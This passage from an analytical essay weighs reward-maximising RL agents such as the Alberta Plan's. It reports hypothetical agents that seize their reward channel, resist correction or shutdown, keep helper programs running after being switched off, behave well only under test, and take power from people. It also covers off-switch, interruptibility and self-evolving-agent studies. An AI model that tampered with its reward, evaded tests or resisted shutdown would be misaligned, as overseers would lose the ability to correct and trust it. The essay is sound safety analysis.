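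But Silver and Sutton propose a neural network, which could do more than add up three readings. It might learn to tell a person walking from a tracker on a paint shaker. Byrnes replies in the FAQ that trained networks give strange results when something searches hard for inputs that maximise their output. Images that researchers generated to maximise an image classifier's output for an object often look nothing like that object. He expects that a resourceful person with years to practise could similarly find text that makes a language model give almost anything top marks. Developers could penalise the agent for straying from familiar situations, but this would also discourage the original plans they want from it.

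Byrnes argues mainly from examples. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a related result, that a small error in a reward can lead to the worst possible behaviour. The paper studies a world with three states and an agent that, like the Alberta Plan's, maximises average reward.

The three states could be stages in arranging a dinner party. An ordinary step is worth 0 to the owner, a step of preparation is worth −1 because it is a nuisance, and the party is worth 100. Each ordinary step has a 1 in 100 chance of bringing an opportunity to start preparing. A robot that takes every opportunity and then holds the party completes a cycle in about 102 steps on average, which gives the owner 99/102, or about 0.97, per step.

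Now suppose the designers notice that people willingly prepare for parties, so they change the reward for preparation from −1 to 2. Holding parties would earn the robot 102/102, or 1 per step, but preparing forever earns it 2 per step. The robot therefore keeps preparing and never holds a party. By the owner's real preferences, it averages −1, the lowest possible score.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a common way of learning a reward from people's choices can produce this error. If someone who dislikes the taste of vegetables chooses them over ice cream for their health, the method would treat that person as enjoying vegetables. The same error could occur in Silver and Sutton's reward network if users reported satisfaction because a plan looked promising. The proofs about bad behaviour cover only the three-state world, where the agent does not deceive anyone. They support Byrnes's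 view that rewards are easy to get badly wrong, but not his predictions about how a powerful agent would respond to correction.

### Turner's objection

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that rewarding an agent during training strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to the reward, but does not necessarily make reward the agent's goal.

Turner considers a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens habits such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot works out what the button does and realises it could press the button itself. Turner sees no reason why it would, because it has come to care about putting rubbish in bins, and pressing the button would turn it into a robot that cared about pressing buttons and left rubbish on the floor.

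He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes without making that their main goal. He also argues that the theorems showing that RL agents end up maximising reward don't apply to real agents, because they require an agent to explore so thoroughly that in the real world it would soon destroy itself. He recommends studying which rewards would build good ways of thinking, instead of looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise.

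Byrnes agrees with some of this. He expects agents to want things in the world that have usually come just before reward. An agent might want someone to press the button without wanting to break into the wall and connect the wires behind it. He also agrees that agents may end up with a mixture of goals. But an agent that wanted paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be no kinder than one that wanted only paperclips.

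Turner's view allows for a more hopeful outcome, in which an agent might happen to act kindly, earn reward for it, and gradually become kind. Byrnes thinks this is unlikely when the reward is for something obvious, such as making a supervisor smile, because a smile is a simpler idea than kindness, comes closer in time to the reward, and predicts it more accurately. The agent would probably learn to want smiles, regardless of how it got them.

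Turner added a note in 2023 saying that his essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without planning with a model of the world. The Alberta Plan's agent uses such a model to plan. Turner thought that the main lessons would carry over to other types of agent, but that the details would affect which values they developed. Exploration is one such detail, because an agent that pressed its own reward button once by accident would become more likely to press it again. Turner suggests keeping the button out of reach until the agent understands what the button does, which would be difficult to guarantee for an agent that explored throughout its life.

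If Turner is right, agents are less likely to become addicted to reward, but they may still resist correction. A robot that refuses to press the button because this would change what it cares about has the same reason to stop people from using the button to change its values. Quintin Pope, whose discussions with Turner led to the essay, says in one of its footnotes that the AI would probably want control over the button to protect its values.

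### Mistakes that learning can correct

An agent that keeps learning can unlearn a misgeneralised goal once its reward falls, as with the robot that took away a child's toys. Byrnes made this point when a reader complained that he had given misgeneralisation too little attention.

He names two exceptions. First, the agent might do something irreversible, such as copying itself to another computer or rewriting its reward, after which correction would come too late. Second, it might deliberately avoid the experience that would correct it. A robot that wrongly believed the kitchen was dangerous would stay out of it and never discover its mistake.

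Correction also has the less obvious drawback of making the agent's values match the reward more closely, including any mistakes in the reward. Suppose a robot is given a badly designed reward based on its owner's fitness tracker, but mistakenly learns to care about the owner's health. It might do no harm at first, but continual learning could teach it to pursue the tracker's readings instead, which would be specification gaming.

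One possible remedy, which Byrnes considered in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025), is to stop updating an agent's desires before they fit the reward too well. He offered no satisfactory way to do this, and it would also depart from the Alberta Plan's temporal uniformity.

### Whether developers would have to solve it anyway

Another reader of Byrnes's 2025 post suggested that developers will be unable to build extremely capable agents without first solving specification gaming. For example, agents rewarded for writing scientific papers might write papers that looked impressive but were wrong. Their developers would make no further progress until they found a general solution, which could also help with alignment.

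Byrnes answered with a thought experiment about a reward button. A person tells an agent to earn a billion dollars and presses the button only after the money has arrived, a waiting period has passed, and someone has checked where the money came from. The person doesn't need to understand the business, just as someone can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. The agent would need to learn from rare and delayed rewards, but Byrnes thinks any AGI will be able to do that. The method would keep producing useful work until the agent could seize the button.

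The reader replied that waiting for people to judge the results would be slow and expensive, and that an agent capable of earning a billion dollars could probably seize the button already. Byrnes and the reader also disagreed about alignment research. Byrnes thinks the button would fail there because people can find a wrong argument convincing, while the reader thinks checking an answer is usually much easier than finding it.

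Developers have a strong incentive to prevent gaming that costs their customers money, and the reader is probably right that this will produce some useful techniques. The incentive is weaker when the gaming harms someone else. For example, the agent that harassed a landlord's tenants would pass the test of whether the money was in the bank, unless the person checking cared how it got there.

Readers cited the lies told by o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, as evidence that reward hacking was already holding developers back. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Byrnes doubted that these lies were reward hacking, because the examples came from use after release, when the model no longer received any reward. The model might have learned to cheat during training, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whether it had. This distinction between training and use would not apply to the Alberta Plan's agent,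 because it would receive reward, and could game it, for as long as it ran.

### Reward function design

Byrnes thinks a safe reward probably exists, because he regards the human brain as an RL system and some people are both very capable and kind. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), he called for more research. He says a 300-page RL textbook will probably devote a few paragraphs to choosing the reward and almost all the rest to maximising it. The Alberta Plan has the same imbalance.

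A small change to the reward can have large effects. A program that gets +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing learns to win, but if its designers swap the two numbers, it learns to lose. Other changes have no practical effect, even if they sound important. A penalty for lying is in practice the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, because the reward system can penalise only the lies it detects.

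He proposes to get around this by making the reward depend partly on what the agent is thinking. In the companion post *Reward Function Design*, he calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on the agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. Silver and Sutton's proposal appears to be of this kind. Human drives, by contrast, can respond to thoughts. If you see a large spider and close your eyes, you still feel uneasy because you know it is there, and a person who secretly betrays a friend may feel bad just thinking about it. An agent with a drive like this couldn't escape the penalty for a lie just by hiding it from other people.

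RL researchers already use a few rewards that aren't behaviourist, such as rewards for curiosity. Sutton has suggested another, in which an agent treats its own learning progress as an internal reward. Nobody has shown how to design such a reward for concern about people, which is much harder to define than learning progress.

Research on the brain might help with the alignment problem. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* supports Byrnes's view that the brain has a learning system, which acquires knowledge and skills, and a mostly hardwired steering system, which supplies goals and rewards. Byrnes complains that neuroscientists interested in AI study the learning system and largely ignore the steering system.

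Sutton might object that choosing an AI's drives infringes its autonomy. Byrnes replies in the FAQ that he was born with drives that led him to love his children, and he doesn't feel less free because of them. An RL agent also has no natural reward that its designers could leave alone. They have to choose one, even if they choose one that ignores people.

Other people have proposed rewards that don't copy human drives. A reader of *Reward Function Design* suggested making agents extremely risk-averse, with a utility of 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the agent's wealth and α sets how cautious it is. Utility can never exceed 1, however rich the agent becomes. If α is 1 and w is in dollars, an agent with nothing would prefer a guaranteed payment of $2.31 to a 90 per cent chance of owning the world. People could therefore buy such an agent's cooperation cheaply. The proposal works only if the agent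 acquires these preferences and people keep their promises to pay.

In July 2026, Byrnes reported his progress in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which concentrates on two drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that someone you like is happy, and "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant to think that they approve of you. Sympathy Reward alone might lead a superintelligent agent to strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Approval Reward could restrain the agent, because in humans this drive develops into pride in being honest and respecting what other people want.

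To build these drives into an agent, developers would first have to find and label its concepts of human feelings. They would then use detectors for things such as faces and speech to make the agent apply those concepts to the people it met. Finally, they would connect the resulting thoughts to reward, perhaps while the agent talked with people who praised or criticised its work.

The agent could still go wrong by caring about teddy bears or failing to care about people. It might be honest only until it was powerful enough to be sure of getting away with a lie. After some wavering, Byrnes concluded that pride in honesty can survive a great difference in power, but only under certain conditions. His favourite plan is to give an agent a strong dislike of being confused and hope that this grows into pride in finding and sharing the truth. He says that he hates this plan and expects it to fail,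 but that every alternative he can think of seems worse.

One remaining problem is when to stop updating the system that supplies the agent's labels for good and bad. Byrnes finds both continuing and stopping unacceptable. If developers keep updating it, the agent will eventually find situations where the labels no longer match what people meant by them. If they stop, the agent's understanding of the world will keep changing until the old labels no longer mean what they once did.

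## The case for not building long-term reward maximisers

Byrnes thinks a safe reward probably exists and wants more people to look for it. Other researchers doubt that any reward would make a sufficiently capable long-term planner safe. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that such an agent would probably seize control of whatever delivers its reward. If they are right, adding a safety step to the Alberta Plan wouldn't be enough, and nobody should carry out its later steps at full scale until someone finds a design that avoids the problem.

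### The box and the camera

In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives the reading as its reward.

To earn more reward, the agent has to work out what reward depends on. It might depend on the number on the box or on the number the camera records. As long as the camera points at the box, the two numbers are the same, so the agent can't work out from past data which hypothesis is right, however much it has.

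A simple experiment can show the agent whether its reward depends on the number the box displays or the number the camera sees. Suppose the agent writes 1 on a piece of paper and holds it in front of the camera while the box displays 0.6. It receives a reward of 1, which rules out the number on the box. From then on, the agent tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera, and the rest of the world matters to it only if it affects what the camera sees.

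In the dinner-party example, the designers had chosen the wrong reward for preparation. Here the box is always accurate, but the agent still ends up ignoring what the box measures. A household robot could go wrong in the same way if its owner's app sent it a reward for each object put away. Even if the app never made a mistake, the robot could learn that its reward came from the app's message and find a way to send the message itself.

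Some invented figures show when the experiment is worthwhile. Suppose the agent thinks there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that reward depends on the camera. The box usually displays 0.6, and the experiment takes ten steps, in which the agent might earn nothing, so it costs at most 6. If reward does depend on the camera, the agent can gain an extra 0.4 on each of the H steps it plans for afterwards:

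Expected gain = 0.001 × 0.4 × H, which is more than 6 if H is more than 15,000

At one decision a minute, 15,000 steps take about ten days, so an agent that plans further ahead than that should run the experiment. If it discounts reward by a factor of 0.99 per step, the extra reward is worth at most 40 in total, or 0.04 after allowing for the 1 in 1,000 chance, so the experiment isn't worthwhile. Under the Alberta Plan's average reward, a one-off loss of reward doesn't count at all, so even a one in a billion chance would justify the experiment. There are good technical reasons for using average reward, but it makes the problem worse.

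Once the agent controls what the camera sees, it can increase its expected reward only by making that control more secure. Cohen and Hutter mention asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans as threats to that control. The agent can always use more energy to reduce the risk a little further, so Cohen and Hutter expect it to compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth and leave people none to live on.

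This last step is more speculative than the experiment. A small hidden device with a dozen backups might protect a maximiser's reward signal better than a war with humanity would. But no level of security is enough for a maximiser, so if it could take over at little risk, its objective would give it no reason not to.

### Whether the Alberta Plan's agent meets the assumptions

The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen quotes and defends in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The table compares them with the agent the Alberta Plan aims to build.

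| Assumption | Does the Alberta Plan's agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does | Not yet, but it would if the plan succeeded |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning something and acts rationally on them | Probably, although the plan says little about exploration |
| It has no strong built-in bias against the idea that its goal concerns the signal itself | Probably, because the plan avoids building in human knowledge of particular tasks |
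| It can test that idea cheaply | Usually, because average reward ignores one-off costs |
| If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it | This depends on what people connect the agent to, which the plan does not restrict |
| An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible | Yes, if the agent becomes as capable as Sutton expects |

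Sutton would find it hard to reject the last assumption, because his own argument for succession includes the claim that the most intelligent beings gain power over time.

The third assumption fails for many simple agents. Cohen grants that an agent that has only seen chessboards would probably treat the board as the whole world and never consider the computer that records the result. The plan's queuing agent would probably be similarly limited. But Cohen expects developers to use advanced agents in the real world, where most of the economic value is. Carmack's Atari-playing robot already watches a real screen through a camera. It is far too weak to be dangerous, but a much more capable robot that took its reward from the score on the screen could try showing the camera a piece of paper with a higher score written on it.

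The fourth assumption need not hold for an agent that stops learning, because experiments can no longer change what it believes about its reward. Cohen doubts that many developers would accept this restriction, since he expects continual learning to be "extremely helpful" for making advanced agents more capable. The Alberta Plan rules out this restriction from the start.

### Whether real agents would pursue the signal

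Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent needn't come to want reward. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that gets 50 tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to use the early tries to find out what produces reward, then do that in the remaining ones. Cohen sees no reason why an agent that had learned this method would use it only in games. The Alberta Plan's agent would need the method often, because its designers intend it for a world that keeps changing.

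This is better evidence that a capable agent could pursue its reward signal than that it would want to. A person can be good at working out how slot machines pay without spending their life in a casino. Cohen attributes such restraint to innate drives that people did not learn from reward and that a pure reinforcement learner would lack. But a learned value function might have a similar effect, as with Turner's robot that would rather put rubbish in bins than press its own reward button.

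If the Alberta Plan's transition model came to include the path from the camera to the reward, planning would favour putting the piece of paper in front of the camera. A real agent's model might never become that detailed, but the agent could still discover the trick by accident, perhaps when a reflection falls across the lens.

Cohen also argues that common safety measures leave the agent's incentive to take control in place. If a person has to approve every action, the agent must avoid looking suspicious, but a plan to take control would require that anyway. Designers could remove the agent's reason to guard its off switch by making it plan as though nobody would ever press it. The agent might still set up a helper program to protect its reward, and the helper would keep running after someone switched off the agent. Richer feedback doesn't solve the problem either, because a user's satisfaction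 report, such as Silver and Sutton propose, reaches the agent through a physical channel, as the camera reading does.

These objections apply to agents that can outwit the people around them. Approval and off switches could still prevent a lot of harm from weaker agents.

### The proposal to forbid long-term planning agents

Two years later, Cohen, Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield proposed a law in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short article in *Science* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). They say that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

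A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. An agent that maximises reward over a long horizon is the main example. The complete Alberta agent fits this definition because it plans with a learned model and its objective has no time limit.

The proposal covers agents that might be harmless. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said that some long-term planning agents would in theory be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody knows how to build them. He would relax the law once researchers could show that a particular design was safe.

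Developers can often test other dangerous products before releasing them, but Cohen and his co-authors think that testing won't work for long-term reward maximisers, because a test of whether an agent would escape human control has to offer it a chance to escape. The agent may take the chance if it is real, and if the agent realises the chance is fake, it has a reason to behave well until people release it. Researchers could try to trick the agent, but Cohen warns that a trick might work for years on weaker agents and then fail on one capable enough to see through it.

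This is a good argument against trusting an agent merely because it passed a test. Testing is still useful, because an agent that fails gives its developers valuable information. In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks while trying to avoid detection. People still found out about these agents, although a more capable one might hide its behaviour better.

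To decide which agents are too capable, Cohen suggests that regulators list the abilities an agent would need to escape control and estimate the resources it would take to train an agent with them. Developers could freely build anything below that level. He would also exempt systems that purely imitate people, because he doesn't expect them to do anything radically superhuman, however good the imitation. Most of the Alberta Plan's early work, including its small test problems, would therefore remain legal, but a large-scale Oak agent would not.

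The simplest measure of resources is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, but it works poorly for an agent that never stops learning. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and an agent performs 10¹⁸ a second while it learns. It would reach the limit after 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, without any change in its design. An agent that learned more efficiently could become dangerous long before it reached the limit. *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) proposes measuring how far an agent acts without human involvement instead. This would fit the Alberta Plan's agent better, although regulators would have to monitor the agent during use as well as training.

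### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative called "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts events without having goals of its own. One part is a world model that generates theories to explain the data. The other uses those theories to answer questions and gives a probability with each answer. If several theories fit the evidence, the system should keep considering all of them and be less confident in its answer.

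The designers want to remove the incentive that the agent with the camera had. They would fix the training objective so that it doesn't depend on what happens in the world after the system answers, so the system can't improve its score by interfering. They also consider limiting the system to counterfactual questions. A forecast that a bank will fail could make itself true by causing customers to withdraw their money, but a forecast of what would happen to the bank if nobody saw the forecast can't make itself true in this way.

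Bengio and colleagues suggest three uses for the system. It could speed up scientific research, help people build more intelligent AI safely, and act as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating how likely each proposed action is to cause harm. For example, a household robot might propose mopping the kitchen with bleach. If the guardrail put the chance of harming the cat at 2 per cent and the owner's limit was 0.1 per cent, it would block the action. But a robot that made 10,080 decisions a week could stay within that limit every time and still cause about ten accidents a week. The limit would have to be much lower, or the guardrail would have to assess whole plans.

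According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from donors, to develop Scientist AI. In *The Scientist AI* (March 2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues described agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the ways a system can act on the world. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

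A mathematical safety case followed in the summer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio and his colleagues, concludes that the constraints that make the predictor accurate also penalise coordinated deception. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents this as a fundamental shift in how to develop safe AI. The system was still under construction in November, according to Be Giant.

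Some critics doubt that a predictor would stay free of goals. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* predicts that it would have the same kind of alignment failures as agents. Bengio argued in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that predictors with agency make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident. Their rarity is reassuring only if training doesn't favour them. Programs that play chess well are also a tiny share of all possible programs, yet training finds them because it rewards good play. The case for Scientist AI therefore depends on showing that agency would not improve a predictor's score.

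Even a predictor with no goals could become part of an agent. Someone could ask it which of 100 actions is most likely to leave them rich in ten years, carry out that action, and then ask again. Together, the person and the predictor would be a long-term planning agent. Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover dangers that arise within the predictor but do not prevent people from using it this way.

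Much of the Alberta Plan's early research could also help build a Scientist AI. Steps 1 to 3 are about learning to predict, which such a system would also have to do well. The two programmes diverge at step 4, where the Alberta Plan's system begins to act for reward.

### Whether people can do without such agents

Many of the benefits that people hope to get from AI require a system that can act as well as predict, and businesses will probably pay more for an agent that runs a warehouse than for a system that only answers questions about it. Bengio and colleagues reply that science, at least, doesn't need agents, because researchers can use a system's predictions to choose which experiments to run.

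Short-term agents might be enough for other work. *Asymptotically unambitious artificial general intelligence* (2020), by Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter, responds to the same worry that an agent might take over the world to control its reward. Cohen's solution, Boxed Myopic AI, puts the agent in a sealed room with a person. The agent maximises only its reward in the current episode, which ends before the door opens, so it would gain nothing by seizing power outside even if it knew how. Cohen admits that this isolation would make the agent inconvenient for many businesses.

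Designers could apply part of the same idea to a household robot by having it maximise reward over only the next ten minutes. It could still tidy a room, and would have no reason to spend years securing its reward. It might fake its reward if this took only a few seconds, so its owner would still need to protect the reward signal. It would also be bad at tasks that required patience, such as learning a skill that took a month to become useful, and the Alberta Plan's agent is meant to handle such tasks.

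Bengio has become more optimistic about useful agents. In an interview recorded in April 2026, he told 80,000 Hours that honesty could be the basis for safety, starting from a predictor that developers do not train by reinforcement learning. Wiblin, the host, reports that Bengio now believes this predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics reply that the approach may not work as well in practice, and that it could arrive too late because other developers are advancing quickly. If Bengio is right, a ban on long-term planning agents could eventually exempt his design.

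### Who would enforce a ban

A ban on long-term planning agents would have to cover every country where someone might build one, and Sutton distrusts any authority with that much power. Cohen proposes treaties under which governments check each other's compliance. This would be less centralised than a world government but would still involve a lot of monitoring. As interim steps, he suggests limiting how much of the relevant hardware can be exported to countries unlikely to keep an agreement, and requiring large companies to reveal more about their safety tests.

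Cohen is not confident that a ban would work. In his essay, he puts the chance that governments pass and enforce suitable laws at 20 per cent, and says this figure errs on the side of optimism. He is similarly optimistic about the other ways humanity might survive, and his estimates add up to 61 per cent, which leaves at least a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe. These are personal guesses, and small changes to several of them would alter the total a great deal. But anyone who accepts his argument about reward would have a reason to attempt a ban even if it would probably fail.

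A ban on long-term planning agents would become harder to enforce if the Alberta Plan's researchers succeeded. Inspectors can find a data centre by its size and electricity use, and governments can track the chips that go into it. If Oak Lab reached its goal of an agent that runs on 20 watts, a person could run a long-term planning agent at home, and inspectors would not find it by counting chips.

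## Whether existing safeguards would work on an agent that never stops learning

Developers already have ways of limiting the danger from AI systems without banning them. They test systems before release, monitor them in use, and correct or switch off the ones that misbehave. If these safeguards also worked on the Alberta Plan's agent, its researchers could reasonably leave safety to whoever eventually put the agent to use. But most of them come from work on language models, and they rely on assumptions that are roughly true of language models:

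- The system people use is the same one that testers examined.
- Much of its reasoning appears in words that a person or another AI can read.
- Much of its behaviour comes from human text, so it starts out with many ordinary human habits.

None of these holds for the Alberta Plan's agent. Under temporal uniformity it learns at every step, so it starts to differ from the tested version as soon as the test ends. Its planning consists of numbers computed from features it invented. An inspector could log every subtask an Oak agent set itself, but might learn only that the agent was trying to raise feature 4,117. The inspector would then have to work out what makes that feature high, such as the hallway being clear or the owner being out. If the agent learned to talk for reward, its words wouldn't necessarily describe its planning. It also starts with no human habits.

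### How long a test result lasts

Suppose testers put a household robot through 1,000 independent trials and it never breaks a safety rule. If it breaks the rule in a fraction p of such trials, the chance of 1,000 clean ones is (1 − p)^1000. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.003:

(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05

The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the robot's violation rate is below about 0.3 per cent under the same conditions. They can rely on this figure for as long as the conditions stay the same, provided the robot never changes. But if it learns at every step, the figure describes only the robot as it was during the test. It may be safer or more dangerous by the following week, and the testers can't tell which from these results.

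Testing a learning robot also changes it, so the trials are not independent. Testers can avoid this by copying the robot, turning off the copy's learning, and testing the copy. They could do this every week, but a robot slightly above the limit has about a 5 per cent chance of passing each time. To be 95 per cent confident that no version above the limit would pass during a year, they would need about 2,300 trials a week without a failure. The robot would still make 10,080 decisions between tests and learn from all of them.

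A limit on how fast the robot changes would keep each test result valid for longer. Suppose each trial is a single decision, and the designers can guarantee that a day's learning changes the probability of any choice, or set of choices, by at most 0.1 percentage points in every situation. The upper bound on the violation rate would then be 0.4 per cent after one day and 3.3 per cent after 30. Some RL algorithms already restrict the size of each update, but they don't guarantee how the agent will behave in situations it has never met. A strict limit would also make the robot slower to learn good behaviour.

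### Interrupting an agent while it learns

Some safety theory deals with agents that are still learning. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for outdoor work to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers consider the outdoor work more important. A more capable robot might learn to disable its shutdown button.

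"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, not as an event in its environment. During the interruption, a fixed policy, such as "stop moving", replaces the agent's usual one. An agent has no reason to avoid interruptions if its own policy keeps approaching the one that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. The paper calls an agent *safely interruptible* if this holds however often people have interrupted it.

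Whether an agent has this property can depend on a small detail of its learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate the value of each action in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate for the action just taken towards a target:

Q-learning: target = reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: target = reward + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

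One of Orseau and Armstrong's proofs uses a world with two states, which could be a hallway and a nursery. A robot earns 0.9 a step if it stays in the hallway, or 1 a step if it goes back and forth between the rooms. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 in total and going back and forth is worth 2.

Now suppose that a parent stops the robot half the times it enters the nursery and sends it back to the hallway, with no reward for that step. Q-learning's target for entering the nursery is still 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, because it uses the value of the best next action, which is still to keep working. Sarsa's target uses the action that the parent forced on the robot, which has a value of only 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. Its target after an interruption is therefore 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and its average target is 1.75. This is less than the 1.8 for staying in the hallway, so the robot learns to stay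 there, where the parent doesn't interrupt it.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. They also show how to repair Sarsa, by having it learn from the action it would have chosen instead of the one it was forced to take. This is encouraging because a small change removes the incentive to avoid or seek interruption.

The proofs require a fixed world with a finite number of situations, and step sizes that shrink over time so that the agent's estimates settle. The Alberta Plan's agent wouldn't meet these conditions. An agent in a changing world has to keep its step sizes large enough to follow the changes, so its estimates never settle. The proofs also use discounted reward. The average-reward algorithm that Wan and colleagues tested on the queuing problem learns from the best next action, as Q-learning does, and may share its advantage, but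 the paper on interruption doesn't show this. Step 4 of the Alberta Plan uses actor-critic methods, which adjust the policy directly. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether methods that search for a policy directly can easily be made safely interruptible.

Their method also has to let the agent explore, so the agent sometimes ignores the button. On one of their schedules, the chance that it obeys at step t is 1 − c/log t, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c is 1, a robot that makes one decision a minute will still ignore about one press in nine after a week. A smaller c makes the agent more obedient but lets it explore less.

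The same paper has a weaker result for an idealised planner that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this planner, but it is a counterexample to the claim that every sufficiently intelligent agent must resist interruption.

A safely interruptible agent disregards interruptions when it learns, which keeps it from learning to avoid them but also from learning what it did wrong. If an owner stops a robot from vacuuming at midnight, it will start again the next night unless someone also changes its reward. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is already correct. They also leave open how to handle planned interruptions. If a robot is shut down at 2 a.m. every night but expects never to be interrupted, it has no reason to turn off the stove beforehand.

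### The off switch as a source of information

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes the opposite approach by having the robot learn from its owner's use of the off switch. The robot aims to do what is best for its owner but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the owner decide whether to switch the robot off.

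Suppose the robot is thinking of throwing away some papers on a desk. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that this would be worth 10 to the owner and a 40 per cent chance that it would be worth -10, because the papers are important.

Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Switching itself off: 0

Asking: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by asking, because the owner will stop it only if the papers matter. "The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell et al.) proves that if the owner always decides correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

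Real owners make mistakes. If this one answers wrongly 5 per cent of the time, asking is worth 5.5, still much better than acting at once. But after watching the owner for a year, the robot might be 99 per cent sure that the papers are rubbish. Acting at once would then be worth 9.8 and asking only 9.4, so the robot would throw them away without asking. With these payoffs, the robot asks only while it is more likely than the owner to be wrong.

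Sometimes this is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But the same result is worrying in an agent that never stops learning, because its incentive to defer to people comes from uncertainty about what they want, and learning usually reduces uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reworks the model and finds that a robot defers less if it is too certain of what a person wants and considers that person irrational. An agent whose owner's wishes keep changing might remain unsure of them, but only if its designers built it to expect such changes.

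The exact results depend on how the model represents beliefs and mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any pattern of belief and irrationality, and calls two of the original assumptions typically unrealistic. All of these results concern a single decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave sequences of decisions to future work, and note that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, use those sources to find out what its owner wants, and decide for itself. An agent that learns from everything it observes would have many such sources.

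The agent that Sutton and colleagues want to build also differs from the robot in the game, because it treats people as part of its environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if a robot treats a press of the switch as a random event, like lightning, asking never beats the better of the other two choices. To use their solution, designers would have to give the agent a different objective, in which reward is only evidence of what people want. This would change the basic design, and would be much easier to do before researchers build the rest of the agent around a known reward.

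### Language-model agents that update themselves

Several recent experiments measure what happens to safety when an agent changes itself after testing. Most use language-model agents that save notes, instructions or tools while their weights stay fixed. Sutton probably wouldn't count this as continual learning, but it raises the same question of whether a test result still holds after the agent changes.

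Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent work through ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down useful strategies. Before this, the agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its memory, it refused 54.4 per cent. It produced working harmful code for 20.6 per cent of requests, up from 0.6 per cent.

They also studied models that had changed their own weights, which is closer to what the Alberta Plan intends. These models trained on tasks they had generated themselves, such as coding problems, and all became less safe. The researchers tested two of them every 10 steps over 200 steps of training and found that safety declined gradually.

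In another case, a simulated customer-service agent behaved safely for dozens of conversations, until it gave a refund in response to an unreasonable request and received a high rating. It learned to associate refunds with high ratings, and by the 60th conversation its safety had dropped sharply. A test after the 50th would have given no warning. The experiment was small, with only ten test questions at each stage, but it shows why retesting on a fixed schedule may not be enough.

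*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models whose memories contained only harmless tasks. All seven became more likely to carry out harmful requests. On one set of web-browsing tasks, the rate rose from 37 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the agents kept adding to their memories, they showed no sign of recovering even after 800 steps.

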